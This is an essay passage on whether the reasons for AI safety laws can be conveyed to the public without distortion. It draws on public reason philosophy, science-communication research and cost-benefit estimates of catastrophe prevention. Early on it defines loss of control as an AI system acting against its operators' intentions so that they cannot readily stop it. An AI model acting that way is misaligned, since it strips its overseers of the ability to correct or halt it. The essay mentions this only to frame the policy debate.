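# Can the reasons for AI safety measures be explained to non-specialists without distortion?

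## What a justification contains and what counts as distorting it

AI safety measures are rules and practices meant to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some are laws, such as a duty to report accidents to a public agency. Others are policies that companies set for themselves, such as a promise to hold back a model until its safeguards work. Most take time or money, and some restrict what people may build, so the governments and companies that adopt them give reasons. Together, those reasons are the measure's justification. They usually come from technical work that few people can check, such as test results, forecasts about future systems, and arguments about how those systems might fail. By the time they reach a voter or legislator, they have passed through summaries, press releases, speeches and news reports. This raises the questions of how much of the original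 reasoning survives, and how much must survive for people who cannot check it to have good grounds for accepting the measure.

A few terms recur in these debates. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model loses that status as better ones appear. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. A test for dangerous abilities, for example, might check whether the model can break into a computer network. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills everyone. Loss of control and extinction are different, though speakers often conflate them. Many losses of control would kill nobody, and people could in principle cause a catastrophe with a system that obeys them perfectly.

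### The five parts

The claim that developers of frontier models should test them for dangerous abilities before release, for example, is only a conclusion. Justifying it requires five things.

| Part | In the argument for testing before release |
|---|---|
| Factual claim | Some frontier models can, or soon will, give real help to a person attempting a serious cyberattack or trying to make a biological weapon. |
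| Evidence | Results of capability tests; trials that compare novices with and without a model; records of actual misuse. |
| Uncertainty | Tests may miss an ability, or overstate what a model would achieve against real defences. Nobody knows how fast the abilities will grow. |
| Value premise | Preventing a rare but very large harm is worth a delay and a cost that fall on developers and their customers. |
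| Link from the risk to the measure | Testing before release would reveal the dangerous abilities in time, and developers would act on what they found. |

The link is easy to overlook because it sounds obvious. It isn't. A person can accept that models help with cyberattacks and still reject compulsory testing, on the grounds that the tests are too weak to find the ability or that a developer who finds it will release the model anyway. Someone else may grant all of that and think the delay costs more than it saves, which is a dispute about the value premise. (Which value premises a state may rely on when its citizens disagree about them is the subject of public reason, the idea that laws need reasons all reasonable citizens can accept.)

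In ordinary speech, people often leave out several of these parts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. These categories differ slightly from the table's, but an evaluation is a value premise, and a causal claim often links the risk to the measure. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out 42.5% of their evaluations, almost as large a share of their definitions, and about a third of their causal claims.

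So an argument can easily lose its value premise and link before it reaches a journalist or press officer. Without them, an alarming finding is not a reason for a law. This evidence comes from podcast guests, who were not drafting statutes, and the language models had to infer what the speakers left out. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

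### Simplifying and distorting

A public version of the testing argument will and should be shorter than the technical one. Simplification means leaving out or rewording detail, often without distortion but sometimes with it. Distortion is a change that would lead a careful non-specialist to a conclusion about the measure that the source does not support. Fidelity is the degree to which a public version keeps the five parts of the original.

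Suppose a developer has a new model attempt 50 practice break-ins on simulated company networks, and it succeeds in 20. The test report names the simulation software, lists its settings, and notes that nobody was defending the networks. A newspaper can omit the software and settings without distorting the report, because those details wouldn't change any reader's view of compulsory testing. But if it omits the lack of defenders, readers will reasonably conclude that the model could break into two out of five real companies, and the case for strict rules will look stronger than the report makes it.

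Every sentence in that newspaper story could be true. True statements can also mislead by reassuring people. A company that announces "our model showed no dangerous abilities in testing" may be reporting its results accurately, but the result means only that the testers failed to bring out any such abilities. A listener who doesn't know this will take the announcement as proof that the model has none, and may decide that current testing is enough.

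Courts and regulators have long had to make this distinction for other kinds of statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), a case about what companies must tell investors, the U.S. Supreme Court separated pure omissions from half-truths. A pure omission is silence to which the circumstances give no special meaning. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information, and the company's announcement about its tests fits that description well. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission takes a similar approach to advertising. It judges an advertisement by the overall impression it creates, so it does not treat every omission as deceptive, even where the missing information would have helped the buyer.

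The FTC judges that impression from the standpoint of a reasonable consumer, and the definition of distortion uses the careful non-specialist in the same way. A summary does not distort merely because an inattentive reader misunderstands it, but one that misleads a careful non-specialist does, even if an expert could fill in what is missing.

Similar changes are common when science is reported to the public. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) paired 800 findings from papers in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science with the versions in news articles or tweets. People with degrees in the relevant fields then rated both. In one pair, the paper reported that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting among adolescents. The public version was about parents and kids in general and suggested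 that such conversations could cause eating disorders.

Across all the pairs, the type of causal relation changed in 54% and the level of certainty in 60%. About a third of the public versions sounded more certain than the paper, in both news and tweets. These figures probably overstate the problem. The raters often disagreed, and the sample left out pairs with almost identical wording, which raises the share of changes. Wührl and colleagues also count any change of label as misreporting, even when the report sounds less certain than its source, and many of these changes wouldn't affect a reader's opinion of a safety measure. Still, the most common change in certainty was that findings the paper presented as somewhat certain became certain.

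Ludwik Fleck, a microbiologist and philosopher who wrote in the 1930s, would have expected that. Wang explains in *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication using Ludwik Fleck's theory* that Fleck thought popular science leaves out technical details and statements that experts contest, so knowledge comes out "simplified, lucid, and apodictic", meaning beyond dispute. Leaving out the technical details is usually harmless, but without the contested statements readers don't see the uncertainty, which is one of the five parts.

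Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, without necessarily changing any fact. One politician may present testing before release as ordinary product safety, like crash tests for cars, and another as a guard against catastrophe, and both can still give all five parts in full. Sociologists use the word more broadly. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) treat frames as shared schemas through which people interpret the world. They found contests between frames in newspapers, social media posts and interviews with AI professionals, including one between AI as a passive tool and AI as a humanlike "digital mind".

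A frame starts to distort when it hides a difference that matters to the decision. Anthis and colleagues give an example from the recycling industry, where "resource recovery" covered both recycling and burning rubbish, which obscured the advantages of recycling. "AI is just a tool" can distort in the same way. People do build and use these systems, but the phrase also suggests that a system does only what its user wants. Whether it does is a factual question, and anyone worried about loss of control thinks the answer is no.

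### Voters, legislators and regulators

Whether an omission matters also depends on what the audience has to decide. Voters choose between candidates and occasionally vote on a measure directly, so they need to know roughly how serious the risk is, how sure the experts are, and who would bear the cost. Legislators decide which companies a law covers, what it requires of them, and where to set any threshold, a measured value above which the rule applies. The link matters most to them because they have to choose this duty over some other one. Regulators apply the finished law to a particular company and model, so they need the evidence itself.

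The newspaper could safely leave out the settings of the simulated network, but a regulator should ask for them, because a developer can make a model look safer by testing it badly. Most voters will never see these details. They rely on deference, which means accepting a claim because a trusted source makes it, without judging the evidence themselves. Legislators also do this for much of what comes before them.

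The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, also tie communication to decisions. In *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), their committee of scholars wrote that good science communication helps people understand the science relevant to a decision, while recognising that other factors will affect what they do. The committee was arguing against a widespread view of what the public needs.

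### The deficit model and what came after it

That view is the deficit model, which holds that people disagree with experts because they lack facts, and that supplying the facts will persuade them. Wang dates the model to the 1960s. In Britain, the 1985 Bodmer report for the Royal Society assumed that people who knew more about science would view it more favourably.

Knowledge of science and approval of it are weakly correlated. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooled surveys from 40 countries and found a small positive correlation. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, analysed answers from about 149,000 people in 144 countries. People who knew more about science tended to think better of it in every country except Morocco. After controlling for income, education and other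 differences, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in science literacy went with an increase of only about 0.16 standard deviations in favourable attitudes. The measure of literacy was crude (one of its three questions was whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine), so the true relationship may differ somewhat.

Sturgis and colleagues note that earlier studies found the link can vanish or reverse on politically contested subjects among groups such as conservatives or religious believers. A disputed law about AI is closer to those subjects than to a survey question about science in general.

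Critics also often cite a case from Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, government scientists tried to restrict sheep farming in the hills there. According to Wang, the farmers thought the scientists ignored local variations in the fallout and knew little about how hill farms work. Giving the farmers more facts about radiation would not have addressed either complaint.

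The National Academies committee gave more general reasons for doubt. The science on an issue is seldom completely settled. It reaches people through the media and other organisations, some of which use it for their own ends. Even well-informed people bring their values to a decision, and a message that suits one audience may fail with another. The committee's chapter on the subject says only that the model "frequently does not hold", while the press release, *New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication* (2016), calls it "wrong", so someone who read only the press release might not expect the findings from those 143 countries.

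AI safety is also difficult to explain because the experts disagree among themselves, and only a small part of their disagreement is about present facts. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that about two thirds of the root disagreements, those that did not depend on another disagreement, were about causal claims and forecasts. Present facts accounted for 19% and values for 11%. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers permanent control of superintelligent AI impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and about whether the world could recover from a bad failure. A legislator who listened to both men could learn from a briefing on what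 current models can do, but she couldn't use it to decide which of them to believe.

Dialogue replaced the deficit model, at least officially. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science and Society* (2003), a House of Lords committee called for more openness and dialogue from scientific institutions in 2000. A UK government report on public attitudes, also published in 2000, described the deficit model as "less relevant today". According to *Dissemination or participation?*, a study of scientists in the Netherlands, under the dialogue model scientists should explain their work in conversation, consult the public about its concerns, and accept that the public may know useful things.

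Practice has changed less than the vocabulary. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) attributes this partly to scientists' training, which leads them to believe that audiences process information rationally, and partly to the institutions they work in. Some organisations now speak of a deficit of trust, but Wang objects that such efforts often keep the old division between knowledgeable experts and uninformed laypeople.

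The rejection of the deficit model may have gone too far. Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, point out that the weak correlations concern textbook knowledge. They say there is substantial evidence that well-designed communication, even if one-way, can change beliefs and feelings when it covers topics such as risks, benefits and the trustworthiness of the source. That seems right, if limited, and it matters here because a justification for an AI law consists largely of claims about risks and benefits and contains very little textbook science. Researchers can test by experiment how well people take in such claims from simplified text and how they interpret stated uncertainty.

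An accurate explanation need not produce agreement. The National Academies committee acknowledged that, from the audience's perspective, there may be no communication problem when people understand the science, weigh it and then act against it. A voter who understands all five parts of the case for testing frontier models has received a faithful justification, even if she votes against the law because she thinks testing is not worth the delay. If she instead supports the law because she believes the model can break into two companies out of five, the justification she received was distorted.

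## Which reasons for a law can be acceptable to everyone

A voter who understands the case for testing frontier models may still vote against a law that requires it. If the law passes anyway, the state can fine developers who skip the tests, and the voter will bear part of the cost through taxes and prices. Defenders of public reason hold that a government that forces people to obey a law should be able to give each of them a reason they could accept. They disagree with political philosophers who think a fair vote is enough to justify the law, and with those who think the law only has to be right.

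### Rawls's principle of legitimacy

The best-known version of this idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls observed that people in free countries who reason carefully still end up with different religions and moral outlooks, and he expected this to continue. Yet governments have to make laws and enforce them with penalties. He concluded that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse (as summarized in Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). By reasonable citizens, Rawls meant people who want fair terms of cooperation and accept that others may honestly disagree on hard questions.

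Later philosophers turned this into the public justification principle. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) states it as a prohibition on enforcing any law that some reasonable person rejects. The principle does not require a government to pass every law that all reasonable people accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places the principle between the standards of consent and truth. A law can meet the principle even if many people never agreed to it, and a law that rests on scripture fails even if the scripture is true, because reasonable unbelievers have no reason to accept it.

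Rawls applied the strict requirement only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, though he thought it usually desirable to settle other political questions that way too. The requirement probably wouldn't cover a duty to test software, but it might cover a law that let officials search data centres or ban the publication of research, because such a law affects basic liberties. Other philosophers, such as Jonathan Quong, extend the requirement to every law.

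### Uncontroversial science and AI risk

Laws rest on facts as well as values. Rawls's rule for facts was that citizens may appeal to common sense and to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". He added little to this, and his successors have mostly neglected the subject, according to *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (Badano and Bonotti, 2020).

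The rule works well for a limit on lead in drinking water. No serious scientist disputes that lead harms children, so a legislator can cite the finding to people of any religion or party. The argument for testing frontier models is harder to fit under the rule, and the difficulty grows at each step:

1. **The test result.** Suppose a model broke into 20 of 50 simulated networks that nobody was defending. Other testers can repeat the exercise, so a legislator may cite it.
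2. **From the test to the world.** Whether the model could break into a company with working defences is a matter of judgement, and specialists differ.
3. **The forecast.** Some supporters of the law fear that later models will escape human control and kill very large numbers of people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. Yann LeCun thinks such fears overstated.
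4. **The link to the measure.** Even people who share the forecast disagree about whether tests would reveal the danger in time.

The first step is acceptable under Rawls's rule, but the other steps may not be, and they contain most of the reason for the law. Most of the disagreement that Koçak and colleagues found about existential risk was also over forecasts and causal claims.

The rule also excludes the forecasts of the law's opponents, since the claim that people will always be able to control AI is just as controversial. But excluding forecasts hurts the law's supporters more, because the public justification principle is a prohibition. The default is to have no law, so opponents can win without a forecast.

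A supporter could instead appeal to the disagreement itself. Any informed person can accept that serious researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and it is reasonable to take some precautions while they do. This argument doesn't depend on a controversial forecast, but it does depend on a value judgment about caution, and it gives little guidance on how much caution to take. A 10% chance of catastrophe would justify far more expense than a chance of one in a million, so a legislator choosing between a cheap measure and an expensive one would still have to estimate the disputed probability.

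### Shared reasons, different reasons and sincere ones

Defenders of public reason disagree about whether everyone must accept a law for the same reason. On the consensus view, as Barrett and Schmidt define it, only shared reasons count, meaning those that every reasonable person gives some weight, even if they disagree about how much. Preventing deaths is such a reason. On the convergence view, each person may draw on all of their own reasons. A religious voter might support compulsory AI testing because she believes people have a duty to protect creation, and a libertarian might support it because a cyberattack violates property rights, even if neither finds the other's reason persuasive.

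Convergence seems well suited to AI policy, where people who agree on a measure often have little else in common. But it also gives them more grounds for objection, because private reasons can then defeat a law as well as support it. Someone who believes that humanity's purpose is to create minds greater than its own could reject a law requiring AI testing on that basis.

Much then depends on how good a law has to seem. Barrett and Schmidt favour a low bar, under which people need only regard the law as better than nothing or as something they can live with. In their example, two people both think having no law would be disastrous. Each has a favourite law that the other considers disastrous, and both rate a third law as OK. If a law had to be everyone's first choice, the government could enforce none of the three, and both people would be left with no law, the outcome they feared. With a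 low bar, the government can enforce the third law.

The example works because both people want some law. Many opponents of AI regulation would prefer no new law to even a mild compromise. Barrett and Schmidt reply that public justification should carry great weight but give way when the moral stakes are high enough. Their argument relies on a theory about how to act when unsure which moral view is correct. On this theory, a person weighs each view by her confidence in it, so a small chance of doing something terrible can outweigh a large chance of doing something slightly wrong. Their examples include laws to protect animals or people in the far future, even though some reasonable citizens think the state owes them nothing. These citizens' objections still count, and they count for more when more people object or object more strongly.

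An exception for high stakes would let a government act on AI risk over some reasonable objections. But nearly everyone in the AI debate believes the stakes are high. Opponents of strict rules point to diseases that AI might cure and to rival states that might get ahead. If each side may override the other whenever it thinks the stakes are high enough, the principle that laws need reasons acceptable to everyone will restrain nobody in the disputes where people most need it.

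Rawls also required citizens to be sincere. In a 1997 essay, he wrote that they exercise political power properly only when they sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer are sufficient, and reasonably think that others could accept them. They may have other reasons too, as long as they believe the ones they would offer are sufficient.

Under convergence the duty must take a different form, because the speaker often doesn't share the reason she offers. For example, an atheist can tell a religious audience that its own beliefs support the law. Rawls called this reasoning from conjecture and allowed it if the speaker thinks the argument follows from her listeners' beliefs and is open about not sharing them.

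Suppose a campaigner who fears extinction talks only about job losses. She meets Rawls's condition if she thinks the job losses alone would justify the law, but not if she thinks the argument is weak and uses it because it polls well. Some campaigns do swap reasons in this way. One check is whether she would still want the measure if the stated reason turned out to be false. Insincerity can also cause distortion in the sense defined in the previous section. Listeners who think the law is about jobs may accept an amendment that protects jobs but removes the safety tests, which would defeat the law's real purpose.

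### The expert problem

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments closed businesses and kept people at home based on models that few citizens could understand. Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an ‘expert problem’?*, finds that theories of public justification tend to lead to one of two bad conclusions about such cases.

One way to decide which facts a law may rest on is to defer almost uncritically to experts. If expert findings count as public reasons, a person who rejects them is unreasonable, and the government need not justify its laws to her on that point. Yet she may simply have failed to understand mathematics that she had no realistic chance of learning. Another way is to accept almost any factual claim as one that a reasonable person might hold, but then public reason offers no guidance about which facts to use. Counting only facts that citizens can assess for themselves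 would avoid both problems, but it would rule out many ordinary laws, including the US Affordable Care Act, which regulates health insurance on the basis of models that very few people understand.

Citizens can't simply defer to experts on AI policy, because experts disagree and citizens would first have to choose between, for example, LeCun and Yampolskiy. If they instead treat every claim as reasonable, they give "AI will certainly kill everyone" and "AI cannot cause serious harm" the same standing as the careful estimates in between.

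Some philosophers reply that science has a special standing. Klemens Kappel proposes that a factual claim belongs to public reason if and only if the experts in the relevant, well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. Cristóbal Bellolio Badiola argues that science has this standing because almost everyone recognizes its rules of evidence. Badano and Bonotti argue that scientific reasons are accessible, meaning roughly that citizens can assess them by common standards even when they don't accept the conclusion.

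Reid objects that experts disagreed during the pandemic about which measures worked, and that their models relied on guesses about how people would behave. The British government said that it was "following the science", but science could not determine who should bear the burdens of a lockdown, and the slogan drew attention away from that choice. AI policy has similar problems, and Kappel's proposal faces another because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. It is therefore unclear which institutions are both independent and well informed enough for their agreement to count.

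Another reply is that citizens can judge the experts without judging the science. Elizabeth Anderson thinks ordinary people can do this by looking at experts' credentials, honesty and agreement with one another. Reid finds this more convincing for climate change, where scientists have agreed on the main points for a long time, than for COVID-19. Johnny Brennan adds that people should also check their own tendency to be overconfident. Melissa Lane wants citizens to question experts directly, which would help them see where the experts are unsure. (The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen warns that experts who must always explain themselves to outsiders may start to favour reasons that outsiders can follow over better ones.)

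Reid thinks these suggestions fit the theory but are demanding. Someone who grew up in a community that distrusts scientists has to do far more work to reach the standard view than someone raised among scientists. If being reasonable requires that work, the theory excludes many people who reason well enough by everyday standards, and including them was part of public reason's appeal. He offers no solution but says theorists need an account of when people should trust testimony.

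The problem is easier to manage if citizens don't have to decide which expert is right. Reid notes that public reason can exclude Donald Trump's suggestion that bringing sunlight inside the body might treat COVID-19, even if it cannot choose between two serious models of infection. Citizens can accept that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree, and roughly how far apart they are, without deferring to either. A justification for a law then needs to report the range of serious estimates, the evidence for them and why they differ. It leaves open how much risk to accept within the range, and expertise about AI gives nobody special authority over that question. As Rost explains, David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing more than other people gives someone the right to rule them.

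### How a law comes about, and whether people accept it

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, judged a law's legitimacy by whether it came out of real discussion among free and equal citizens. Rost contrasts this test with that of Rawls, who asked whether citizens could accept the reasons for the law. Two testing laws could have the same text and justification but be made in different ways. Legislators might debate one for months and hear from developers, critics and the public, while a few company scientists draft the other and the legislature passes it overnight. Both could pass Rawls's test, but only the first would have much chance of passing Habermas's.

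A fair process is especially valuable when nobody can prove which values are correct. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that moral disagreement leaves a gap in the justification for the values developers build into AI systems, because developers cannot point to values that everyone knows are right. Supporters of democratic methods hope to fill this gap by giving everyone affected a say, but Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor democratic procedures are enough on their own. Their reasoning also applies to how much caution an AI law should impose.

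But a fair process doesn't correct false information. If citizens are given a distorted test result, they could spend months debating as equals about a danger the test never measured. Citizens who make a law by Habermas's method therefore still need a faithful account of the evidence.

An authority with a good track record would need to explain less. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. They needn't understand each directive if they can see how well the authority has performed. People can judge a food safety agency this way. An agency that warns of an AI catastrophe has no record of predicting such catastrophes, but it might earn some trust by correctly predicting smaller things, such as when models will pass a given test.

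All these tests concern normative legitimacy, the right to make and enforce a rule. Sociological legitimacy is people's acceptance of a rule or an authority as rightful. The idea goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who described systems of authority as resting on belief. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) shows that the two kinds of legitimacy can differ widely. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. People also become less willing to question an institution once they depend on it every day, which could protect the makers of widely used AI systems from scrutiny.

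Conversely, Abiri (2026) concludes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance doesn't guarantee public recognition, using social media as an example. Platforms gave far more people a way to publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech.

Polls on AI laws measure only sociological legitimacy. A legislator can infer from strong support that people will probably accept a law, but not whether they would still accept it if they knew how weak some of the evidence was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* calls coercion the standard object of public justification, and a company that voluntarily limits its own product for safety does not coerce anyone the way a state does. But Stone and Mittelstadt think private power can also need justification. A developer that decides alone how dangerous a model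 it may release also decides what risks other people face. Publishing careful reasons and hearing complaints would improve those decisions, but would not explain why the company should be the one to make them.

### Replacing a contested value premise

One way to make a justification acceptable to more people is to change its value premise. Shulman and Thornley try this with the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, have often argued that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives.

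Shulman and Thornley see two problems with arguing in politics that governments should prevent extinction because it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Many people don't believe it would be. The argument also implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. They might, for instance, have to cut medical care and pensions to pay for sealed underground colonies, and no democratic government could keep such a policy for long.

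They replace it with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. In its simplest form, the formula is:

**Benefit = people protected × reduction in each person's risk of death × value of a statistical life**

The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and its range started at about $7 million.

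Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that a ten-year programme against all three dangers would cost the United States less than $400 billion and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so if a catastrophe happened, an average person's chance of dying would be at least 5 in 9. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
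2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Agencies count later benefits for less than immediate ones. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and loses 7% of its value a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programme passes, since $646 billion is more than $400 billion. It would still pass if only Americans alive today counted, because they would receive about 80% of the benefit. People who care nothing for future generations can therefore accept the conclusion.

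They still have to accept the 0.1 points, though, and that number isn't derived from data. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Their best estimate is higher, at 0.5 points. The table gives results for both their figures and applies the same formula to three smaller ones.

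| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | American lives saved on average | Benefit in today's money | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 907,500 | $3,230 billion | $8.10 |
| 0.1 points | 181,500 | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.062 points | about 112,000 | $400 billion | $1.00 |
| 0.05 points | 90,750 | $323 billion | $0.80 |
| 0.01 points | 18,150 | $65 billion | $0.16 |

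On these cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.062 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. With the main $11.8 million figure, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

Disagreement about the size of the danger can easily bring a programme's estimated benefits below its costs. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for the century, 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, into a risk of about 1.85% for the coming decade. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of that risk. If a sceptic thinks the true risk is ten times smaller but agrees that the programme would remove the same share, the reduction is 0.01 points and each dollar buys 16 cents of benefit. She can accept every value premise in the calculation and still reasonably reject the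 programme.

The new argument replaces a disputed value premise with one that American agencies already apply, but it still depends on a controversial forecast, so it removes only one of the two obstacles to public justification. Shulman and Thornley's argument about pandemics comes closer to meeting Rawls's rule about science. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. This calculation relies on how often such pandemics have happened, but AI has caused no comparable disaster to base one on.

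Only about $10 billion of the programme would go to AI, for research on safety and governance. That spending alone would break even if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe, and even many sceptics might grant that much. But the calculation doesn't cover compulsory testing or delaying a model's release, where the main costs would fall on developers and customers. A legislator couldn't cite this result in support of those measures without working out their costs and effects separately.

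A longtermist who uses this argument may care more about future generations than about the benefits she describes to voters. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists should commit to the limits that cost-benefit analysis sets and not lobby in private for more. If they want extra spending on things that mainly help future people, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, they should openly persuade other citizens to value them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 each a year for this, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. A longtermist who kept to these rules would satisfy the duty of sincerity, because she would not ask for more money than the public reason justifies.

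### The case for democratic scrutiny

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that experts should settle such assumptions among themselves. They criticise the study of existential risk for depending on what they call a techno-utopian approach, which combines longtermism, a wish to enhance humans through technology, and a moral theory that seeks the greatest total well-being. They argue that few people hold all of these views, yet researchers who do are advising governments on behalf of humanity.

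Part of their complaint is that technical terms conceal values. Under one influential definition, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology. A peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, also covers more than extinction. But journalists often distort his estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century by reporting it as the chance of extinction.

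Shulman and Thornley avoid the longtermist value premise but don't entirely avoid this problem. They use Ord's 10% for AI as the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people, although his category includes permanent dystopias that might kill far fewer. The 1.85% may therefore be too high as an estimate of deaths from these sources. (It could also be too low, since they note that it leaves out pandemics that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects.)

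Cremer and Kemp also warn that putting a number on a personal judgement makes it look like a measurement. Expected value, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome is by its probability, works best when people know the probabilities fairly well. When they don't, a large enough outcome can justify almost anything. They cite a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed a 1% chance that 10<sup>54</sup> people could exist in the future. On that assumption, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. Shulman and Thornley's method excludes such calculations because it counts the deaths of living people at ordinary dollar values. But their figure of 0.1 points is still a judgement, and a reader who sees only "$646 billion" may not realise it.

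The options experts leave out also matter. Ord recommends research on making advanced AI safe, and Cremer and Kemp ask why he doesn't recommend delaying, stopping or democratically controlling its development. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures are also research and governance work. Cost-benefit analysis can rank only the options it includes, so citizens who would prefer a moratorium will not find one in the results.

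Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly, and to study how likely a catastrophe is separately from how bad it would be. They would also send policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and have a wider group of ordinary citizens approve them. They argue that people who bear a risk should help decide whether to accept it, that diverse groups reach more accurate judgements than uniform ones, and that voters can stop extreme measures taken in the name of preventing a catastrophe.

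The appeal to shared danger is the strongest of these. Shulman and Thornley infer what citizens want largely from wages in risky jobs, but the extra pay a roofer demands for a slightly higher chance of a fall reveals little about how much caution he wants against a disaster that kills most of humanity. An assembly could ask him directly. The claim about accuracy needs more support in the case of AI. Steingrüber and Baum examine a related argument, Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large group of voters is almost certain to choose correctly. In its basic form, the theorem holds only if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Nobody has shown that citizens, or even experts, meet the second condition when they estimate the chance of losing control of AI. Cremer and Kemp support the claim that voters act as a brake with evidence that democracies prevent famines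 and make war less likely, but neither finding concerns measures against a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

The two proposals could be combined. An assembly considering Shulman and Thornley's programme could start from the break-even point instead of their estimate. Members would learn that, on stated assumptions about the value of a life and of later benefits, the spending is worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They could change those assumptions to see how the threshold changes, then hear from experts who think the true chance is above that threshold and experts who think it is below it.

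## What experiments show about simplified science and stated uncertainty

The members of such an assembly would get most of their information from briefings in plain language, and an honest briefing would admit that the experts are unsure. Science communicators worry that plain language may make readers too confident in their own judgement, and that admitting uncertainty may make them trust the experts too little. Psychologists have tested these worries many times, but mostly with texts about health, climate change and official statistics, and only a few of the experiments concern AI.

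### Easy texts and confident readers

People tend to find a scientific claim more convincing, and feel better able to judge it without help, when the text supporting it is easy to read. This is called the easiness effect, and the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues have studied it since 2012. In their first experiment, people with no medical training read short arguments for medical claims. One version used many technical terms, and the other replaced them with everyday words. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgment more and felt less need to consult an expert, although the medical question was equally complicated in both versions.

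Scharrer and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, found the same with real journalism. According to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, 73 Germans without scientific training read two articles from popular science magazines and two from magazines for experts, then said how they would advise a friend on the health issue. They relied more on their own judgement after reading the popular articles. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* raised the question of whether lay readers would feel as sure of themselves about tectonic uplift as about coffee and strokes.

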